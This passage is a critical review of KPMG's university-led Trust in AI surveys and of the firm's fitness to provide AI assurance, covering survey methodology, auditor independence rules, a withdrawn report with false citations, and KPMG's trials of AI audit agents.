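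People in emerging economies are probably more positive about AI than people in rich countries, but by less than the reported 18 percentage points. Pew found that 89 per cent of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with a median of 55 per cent across its 25 countries. This is consistent with the KPMG-supported survey, in which Indians rated existing safeguards highly. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), which covers 30 countries, links excitement about AI to people's economic outlook.

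In advanced economies the samples look more representative, though they may still include too many people who are keen on AI. Half of the Australian respondents in late 2024 used AI at least every few months. A year and a half later, the Australian National University's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026), a project with Google, put the share who had ever used generative AI slightly lower. KPMG's question covered AI more broadly, which could explain its higher figure, but use had also had time to grow before the later survey. Another survey supports KPMG's finding that trust is low in Australia. Laguilles (2026), in *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*, reported that 26 per cent of 1,442 adults would consider using an AI agent, software that carries out tasks for its user, while 51 per cent would not.

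Other differences come from how researchers word questions and count answers. Pew found no country where more than three in ten adults were mainly excited about AI, whereas Gillespie and colleagues found that 60 per cent were at least moderately excited. Pew asked respondents to weigh excitement against concern, while the other survey asked about each emotion separately. Campbell (2026), in *The hidden reason AI rollouts are falling short*, reported that 29 per cent of consumers worldwide trust companies to use AI responsibly. Gillespie and colleagues found "high" confidence in commercial organisations among 23 per cent of people in advanced economies and 39 per cent in emerging ones. Those figures look compatible with Campbell's, but including people with "moderate" confidence raises them to 60 and 75 per cent.

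The public's demand for AI regulation is one of the more reliable findings. Gillespie and colleagues cite several independent surveys, including ones from the UK, the EU and the US, in which the public also wanted this.

### Changes between 2022 and 2024

The fall in trust between 2022 and 2024 is more reliable than the level of trust in any one country. The team recruited separate samples in the same way both years, so a bias towards keen graduates should largely cancel out when the years are compared.

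Some of the questions changed, however, including the one that asked workers whether their organisation used AI. The share who said it did rose from 34 to 71 per cent. In 2022 workers could answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". In 2024 they chose from a scale from "not at all" to "to a very large extent", and the researchers counted the answers above "not at all" as use. A worker who knew of one chatbot in one department might have answered "don't know" in 2022 and "to a small extent" in 2024. AI use at work surely grew a great deal, but the new question may account for part of the increase.

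The report's text and tables also disagree in places. The text gives average worry in 2022 as 2.4 on a five-point scale, but the appendix gives 2.6, which matches the country figures. Gillespie and colleagues report that the importance of assurance mechanisms rose from 5.0 to 5.6 on a seven-point scale, with increases in all 17 countries. But the country figures for 2022 average 5.3, and Brazil's figure fell from 5.9 to 5.6. Both measures still rise overall after correction, but the increase is a third smaller for worry and about half as large for the importance of assurance.

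### What the trust model can explain

Gillespie and colleagues used a structural equation model to find which attitudes are associated with trust in AI and which with accepting its use. This kind of model combines related answers into a score for an underlying attitude, allows for random error in individual answers, and estimates several links between attitudes at once.

The model has four predictors:

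- Institutional confidence is the belief that current laws and safeguards make AI safe, together with confidence that governments, companies, universities and healthcare institutions will use it in the public interest.
- Expected benefits are the good results that people expect from AI.
- AI literacy covers knowledge, training and the ability to use AI.
- Perceived risks are people's concerns about harm.

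The links are measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores spread. If two people differ by one standard deviation in institutional confidence but are alike on the other three predictors, their predicted trust differs by 0.62 standard deviations. Similarly, a difference of one standard deviation in trust goes with a difference of 0.43 standard deviations in acceptance.

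Institutional confidence is linked to acceptance by two routes. The route through trust is 0.62 × 0.43, or about 0.27, and there is a direct link of 0.17, so the total is about 0.44. The same calculation for the other predictors gives:

| Predictor | Link to trust | Direct link to acceptance | Total link to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional confidence | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
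| AI literacy | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Perceived risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

Institutional confidence is far ahead as a predictor of trust, but expected benefits come much closer to it as a predictor of acceptance.

The model accounts for 79 per cent of the variance in trust, meaning the differences between people's scores, and 72 per cent of the variance in acceptance. These figures are remarkably high for a survey of attitudes, which is a reason to be suspicious of them. All the answers come from one questionnaire that each person filled in once. Someone who is optimistic about technology, or who tends to tick the right-hand side of a scale, will score high on several attitudes at once, and the resulting correlations add to the variance the model accounts for.

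The attitudes also overlap. The trust score includes agreement that AI applications are "safe and secure to use", while institutional confidence includes the belief that current rules make AI use safe. Confidence that organisations will use AI in the public interest is close to trust in AI too. On its own, confidence in these organisations has a correlation of 0.54 with trust, which corresponds to 29 per cent of the variance. The other predictors and the correction for measurement error presumably account for much of the rest of the explained variance.

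Gillespie and colleagues write that causality "cannot and should not be inferred" from their data. Yet they call the predictors "drivers" and describe their "influence" and "impact". The influence could also run the other way, since a person who already trusts AI may assume that the authorities have it under control. The survey contains some evidence for this. Most respondents knew of no law or policy on AI in their country, so few can have based their trust on the content of the rules. People in countries covered by the EU's AI Act also rated their safeguards no higher than people in other advanced economies did. The researchers point out that the Act's first obligations took effect only in February 2025, after the survey had ended. That is a fair explanation, but it means the survey could not test whether this law builds trust.

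The results resemble those of the team's 2023 model, so they are unlikely to be a fluke. But a similar questionnaire can repeat the biases of the first. Surveying the same people before and after a new law would be a much better test of whether regulation increases trust.

### Would assurance make people trust AI more?

For KPMG, the most useful finding is that four in five people would be more willing to trust an AI system with assurance mechanisms in place. Respondents rated eight statements that began "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…". On average, 83 per cent agreed at least "somewhat":

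| Mechanism | Agree (%) |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86 |
| Somebody monitors accuracy and reliability | 84 |
| The organisation trains employees in responsible and safe use | 84 |
| Humans can correct, override or challenge the output | 84 |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern responsible use | 84 |
| The system adheres to international AI standards | 83 |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82 |
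| An independent third party assures the system | 74 |

In the report's summary, Gillespie and colleagues apply the figure "four in five" to a group of mechanisms that includes third-party assurance, but for third-party assurance alone the accurate figure is three in four.

The question is hypothetical, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. Few people would object to someone monitoring a system's accuracy, and the question didn't mention a price, a delay or a choice between safeguards. It also didn't measure how much more people would trust the system. Someone who would move from "completely unwilling" to "unwilling" could truthfully agree with all eight statements and still refuse to use it.

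The answers do show that people like the idea of safeguards, and the ranking is somewhat informative. Third-party assurance was eight points behind the next mechanism. People may care less about it, or they may not know what "assuring" an AI system means. The survey results can't distinguish between these explanations. The survey also had no question about whether respondents would accept an accounting firm as the third party, or whether they would still want one that the AI's owner had chosen and paid.

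Researchers could get closer to an answer by running an experiment. They could offer the same medical chatbot to two randomly assigned groups, tell one group that an independent firm had examined it, and record how often each group followed the chatbot's advice. They could then vary the firm and the depth of the examination. More trust would be good only if the assurance was sound, because assurance that made people trust a poor system would do harm.

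The finding could support a claim in KPMG's marketing that most people say they would welcome independent checks, but it is not evidence that buying an assurance report will make a company's customers trust its AI.

### Reception

The press has mostly repeated the findings, sometimes wrongly. BusinessWorld's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* reported that 58 per cent of respondents viewed AI as untrustworthy, when 58 per cent had viewed it as trustworthy. Melbourne Business School's short list of press coverage includes a story with the same headline. Two of the other three items lead with workers who misuse AI or hide their use of it.

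Scholars have used the surveys as evidence of differences between countries. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the academic literature, cites the 2023 report for the gap between Western countries and emerging economies such as Brazil and India. The review adds that researchers do not understand these differences well, and calls for more varied samples, uniform measures and repeat studies across cultures.

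Few detailed criticisms of the surveys, or public government assessments of their methods, appear to exist. A critic has to start from Gillespie and colleagues' own method notes and tables, which are more detailed than those of many commercial surveys.

KPMG also runs its own surveys of chief executives and other senior managers, asking about their businesses, including their plans for AI. These people are potential KPMG clients, and their answers describe what managers expect or intend, which can differ a lot from what their staff and customers think. These surveys and *Total Experience*, a report that KPMG withdrew, are separate from the university-led series.

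## Is KPMG well placed to check other organisations' AI?

### The case for accounting firms

The Big Four already earn money by checking companies' environmental and social reporting, and hope AI will be the next such market. *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) quotes Richard Tedder, an audit partner at Deloitte, who expects companies to want assurance over any AI that manages critical functions. Marc Bena, PwC's UK chief technology officer for audit, argues in a PwC UK announcement that companies build trial versions of AI products and then hesitate to launch them, and that independent assurance could give them the confidence to go ahead.

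A specialist testing company could make the same arguments. The case for accounting firms in particular is that they have written standards for collecting evidence and reporting a conclusion, regulators inspect their audits, and they have offices in most countries. If an attestation turns out to be negligent, the client may also be able to sue a firm that can afford to pay.

Size also makes it easier for KPMG to avoid depending on any one client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI, counts accounting firms among the possible auditors. It recommends that no auditor depend on one client for a material share of its revenue, which other fields often define as 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. A large KPMG member firm would easily meet that limit, while a start-up with five customers could not. The partner who looks after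 a client may still feel considerable pressure to keep it.

### The case against

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how to design outside audits of AI, cites evidence from other industries that this affects audit quality. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when their fees came from a common pool than when the audited company paid them. Research on financial audits found lower quality where clients had shown an interest in buying other services from the auditor later.

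The second finding is awkward for KPMG, which sells both advice and assurance on AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for strict boundaries between the two. Having a public body appoint the auditor would reduce the problem but not remove it. As *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) points out, the audited company could still buy other services from the auditor.

The firms usually reply that their reputation keeps them honest, since one bad report could cost them more than a lenient one would earn. This works only if somebody finds out that the report was bad. A company's collapse can expose a poor audit of its accounts, but an AI system that wrongly rejects loan applicants may never attract attention, and the attestation may go to only a few readers.

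Technical depth is another weakness. Pragasen Morgan, a partner and UK technology risk leader at EY, another Big Four firm, told Kissin in 2025 that neither EY nor its rivals were ready to give complete assurance over an AI model. Models change over time and do not always respond to the same situation in the same way, and a firm could face large liabilities if a product it had assured went wrong. That risk gives the firm a reason to be careful, but also a reason to word its conclusion so narrowly that it is hard to be wrong.

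Accounting firms also get audits wrong. In 2023 the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, fined KPMG's UK firm £21 million over its audits of Carillion, a construction company that collapsed in 2018. In 2022 it had fined the firm £14.4 million because staff gave its inspectors misleading information about audits, including one of Carillion. KPMG apologised. Supporters of the Big Four can fairly answer that a regulator found and punished these failures, whereas no regulator inspects most AI assurance.

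### Which independence rules apply

The label "AI assurance" does not determine which rules a firm has to follow. That depends on the type of engagement:

| Work | Independence rules |
|---|---|
| Audit of a company's accounts | The strictest rules, which also limit what else the auditor may sell to that company |
| AI attestation under ISAE 3000 or for a SOC 2 report | Independence from the client, under the rules for assurance other than audits |
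| Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Separate rules for certification bodies, which may not advise on the management system they certify |
| Advice, readiness assessments and most model validation | A general duty of objectivity for accountants, but no requirement of independence |

ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to follow the international ethics code for accountants, or rules at least as demanding. For assurance other than audits, the code is less strict about services that other firms in the same network sell to the client. One KPMG member firm might therefore advise on an AI system that another later attests to. The code does not automatically forbid this, but the attesting firm would have to consider the conflict if it knew of it.

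In the UK, the FRC's Ethical Standard includes requirements for assurance practitioners as well as auditors, according to the FRC's *Audit and Ethical Guidance*. The standard bars a firm from taking part in its client's management decisions. If a firm's consultant chose the error limit for a bank's lending model and the firm then gave assurance over that model, it would come close to breaking this rule.

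The American rules on auditor independence are strict, but they protect audits of accounts. They can stop KPMG selling certain AI services to a company whose accounts it audits, but they barely apply to an AI attestation for anyone else, so other buyers get less protection.

### The withdrawn report

*Total Experience*, the report KPMG later withdrew, came out in October 2025. It covered customer service and included case studies of companies that supposedly used AI agents. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, examined the report's sources in June 2026.

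All 45 citations belonged to the case studies. In GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, the investigators judged that five were accurate and that 28 were altered versions of real sources, mostly with the wrong title and often with the wrong author or date. They could not trace the other 12. In a second table, they recorded whether each source they could trace supported KPMG's claim. Twelve did, seven did so partly and 14 did not. Combining the two tables gives:

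| Type of citation | Supported the claim | Partly supported it | Did not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |
| Untraceable (12) | not assessed | not assessed | not assessed |

Correcting the references would not have fixed the report. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the altered ones. The source for the case study on UBS, the Swiss bank, was real and correctly titled, but it did not describe AI agents.

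Some of the errors would be hard to explain if anybody had read the sources. KPMG cited a press release from 2019 as evidence that a Japanese railway company used AI agents, which were not on the market until years later. It also cited an article about KPN, a Dutch telecoms company, in which the agents mentioned are human. KPMG wrote that the airline Emirates had a chatbot called Sara that could change passengers' flights, but Sara is a robot that cannot change bookings.

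GPTZero sells a tool for finding false citations and promotes it at the end of the investigation, so it profits from alarming results. It also graded strictly. For example, it gave one source only partial credit because it thought a human researcher would not have picked such a poor one. GPTZero infers from the pattern of errors that KPMG used an AI research tool. This is likely, but the investigators did not see how KPMG's staff worked.

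The Financial Times checked several passages and contacted the organisations, so the evidence that the claims were false does not depend on GPTZero's software. International Accounting Bulletin relayed the organisations' answers. UBS called the claims about it "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways said its description was "not accurate", and Transport for London found its own "misleading". NHS Greater Manchester said the claims did not really align with the press release that seemed to be their source.

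KPMG took the report down and began to review how its staff had produced it. A spokesperson said the firm expects its people to follow its guidelines on responsible AI, including human oversight to validate content, according to *KPMG pulls report on AI usage due to apparent hallucinations* (2026). KPMG does not appear to have published the review's outcome. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper had covered the report before KPMG withdrew it, and GPTZero found chatbots citing it.

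The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* concluded that KPMG had shown it could not handle what it was trying to sell. That goes a little too far, because the people who carry out attestations don't write the marketing reports, and an attestation has to go through reviews that a marketing report does not. EY, one of KPMG's closest rivals, had withdrawn a report over similar allegations a month earlier, so the episode is also a poor reason to prefer EY.

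KPMG had a policy that people should check AI output, but nobody seems to have checked whether they did. A tester of the Trusted AI framework should look for this kind of control failure in a client. KPMG International obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in December 2025, about two months after the report went online, and the report stayed online for another six months. The certificate may not have covered the team that wrote the report, but a customer could easily have assumed that it did.

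### Two Australian cases

In early 2026 it emerged that KPMG's Australian firm had fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to answer questions in an internal training test about AI. The firm had caught more than two dozen people using AI to cheat in internal tests since July 2025. Its chief executive, Andrew Yates, said such use was hard to control because people had taken up AI so quickly.

KPMG deserves some credit for looking for the cheating and for punishing a partner. But its staff were cheating on training tests before they had chatbots. In 2021 the American audit regulator fined the same firm US$450,000 after more than 1,100 of its people had taken part in sharing answers. Training certificates help an assurance firm show that its staff are competent, so a client has reason to ask how the firm supervises the tests. The Trust in AI surveys suggest that staff at many other employers also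 break AI policies, but few of those employers sell AI assurance.

In the other case KPMG was the victim. In 2023 a group of Australian academics apologised for a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into the consulting industry. One of them had used Google Bard, a chatbot, to help write it, and Bard had invented scandals involving the Big Four. The submission accused KPMG of involvement in a wage scandal at the 7-Eleven chain, and criticised its auditing of the Commonwealth Bank, which it had never audited. KPMG complained, with good reason. Two years later its own report made false statements about other organisations, probably also because AI had invented them.

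### AI in KPMG's own audits

KPMG uses AI in auditing, which is much more demanding work than marketing. Its audit platform, KPMG Clara, dates from 2017 and gained a generative AI assistant in 2024, according to CFO Brew's *KPMG unveils generative AI integration in its smart audit platform* (2024). KPMG (2025) announced in April that it was adding AI agents to the platform, which more than 95,000 auditors use.

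The US firm launched a new version, KPMG Clara intelligence, in November 2026. Its agents link the client's data to risk assessments and audit tests, and write first drafts of the documentation. Auditors direct the agents and review their work. Umesh (2026) reported in *KPMG launches AI-enabled audit platform in the US* that the firm plans to use the system in all its audits of private companies from 2027.

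That same month the UK firm described a more ambitious trial called Project Exponential. More than 100 agents worked through every phase of an audit of a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies on the London stock market. Umesh (2026) reports in *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* that a team ranging from partners to junior accountants built the system in four months. KPMG carried out its ordinary audit at the same time and did not use the agents' work to sign off the accounts.

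*KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans* (Ingham, 2026) reports an interview with Cath Burnet, the firm's UK head of audit. She said that the agents went deeper than the human team in several areas, sometimes asked better questions, and digested large amounts of data much faster. AI also allows auditors to test every transaction instead of a sample, which Burnet compared to stretching a net right across a river.

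People still set the agents' objectives, gave them information from earlier audits, checked their work and signed off the results. In one case an auditor had to step in because an agent had failed to match regulations with the company's documents. Kobie (2026) reported in *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* that the system is not yet ready for thousands of audits, and Burnet said few companies have clean enough data for it. KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits.

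KPMG judged the trial itself. Burnet said that the agents' work agreed with the ordinary audit "in most cases", but press accounts of the trial do not include the number of disagreements or which side was right. Agreement is also an imperfect measure, because the agents had information from past audits and could have repeated the same mistakes. A harder test would be to plant known errors in a copy of a company's accounts and count how many each team finds. The system logs every interaction with a timestamp, according to the Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*, so KPMG has records that an outsider could review.

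KPMG's experience of running 100 agents on real accounts should help it examine other companies' agents, because its staff will have seen how agents fail and what a useful log looks like. However, an earlier FRC review found that the large firms did not track how AI tools affected the quality of their audits. A KPMG representative told the Financial Times that measuring this was a "subjective matter" and that the firm carefully monitored adoption, aiming for every auditor to use AI on every engagement. Adoption figures don't show whether audits have improved or worsened, and a competent assurance provider would not accept them from a client as evidence that its AI worked well.

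The FRC now allows for the use of such agents, but the human auditor is always accountable, according to its *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). In November 2026 the regulator added guidance on independence. An auditor's AI may turn up something useful to the client's managers, and passing it on can become advice. Umesh (2026) explained in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* that the risk is greater when the auditor did the work for a purpose other than the audit. The FRC also warned firms not to overhype their AI to sell extra services, according to Hodge (2026) in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*. That week KPMG's US firm, which the FRC does not regulate, was promoting its new platform with a promise of "quality, insights, and a better experience".

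### Selling AI and checking it

KPMG gets many of its tools from companies whose products its clients also use. It promotes its strategic alliance with Microsoft on its audit technology page, *AI and technology*. Microsoft is also one of the suppliers for KPMG's AI Trust services, and its Azure cloud hosts Digital Gateway, KPMG's platform for tax work.

In May 2026 KPMG (2026) announced an alliance with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Everyone at KPMG gets access to Claude, the two companies will develop products together, and the US firm becomes a preferred consultant for introducing Anthropic's AI to companies owned by private equity firms. KPMG says the two will embed "AI assurance" in how they design and operate AI systems. Building checks into a product is good practice, but it is part of making the product. If KPMG helps a company install a Claude agent and the company's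 lender later asks for independent assurance over it, KPMG should not provide that assurance, even if it does not audit the company's accounts.

An alliance with a supplier does not automatically disqualify KPMG from examining systems that run on the supplier's technology, since hardly any large assurance firm could avoid Microsoft. But a reader of an attestation should be able to find out whether the firm earns money from selling the system it examined or from recommending the system's developer.

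KPMG has itself submitted to outside checks. Arun Rajappa, who leads risk management at the US firm, said that it had its own agent independently tested and certified before putting its name behind it. The agent received the AIUC-1 certificate after demanding tests. But KPMG also agreed to join the consortium that helps to shape the AIUC-1 standard, and a co-founder of the certifier spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". The certifier's customer was therefore also a possible future partner, and KPMG's own clients should ask about ties of this kind.

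KPMG has a commercial interest in AI regulation too. The Big Four expect some of the demand for AI assurance to come from companies that want to confirm they comply with the rules, so a law requiring independent checks would bring these firms work. That is a reason to look closely at the details of what accounting firms propose, though not an argument against such a law, which most of the public might well support. Proposals that a public body should appoint AI auditors, or that firms should not advise the companies whose AI they check, would be more persuasive coming from KPMG because they would cost it money.
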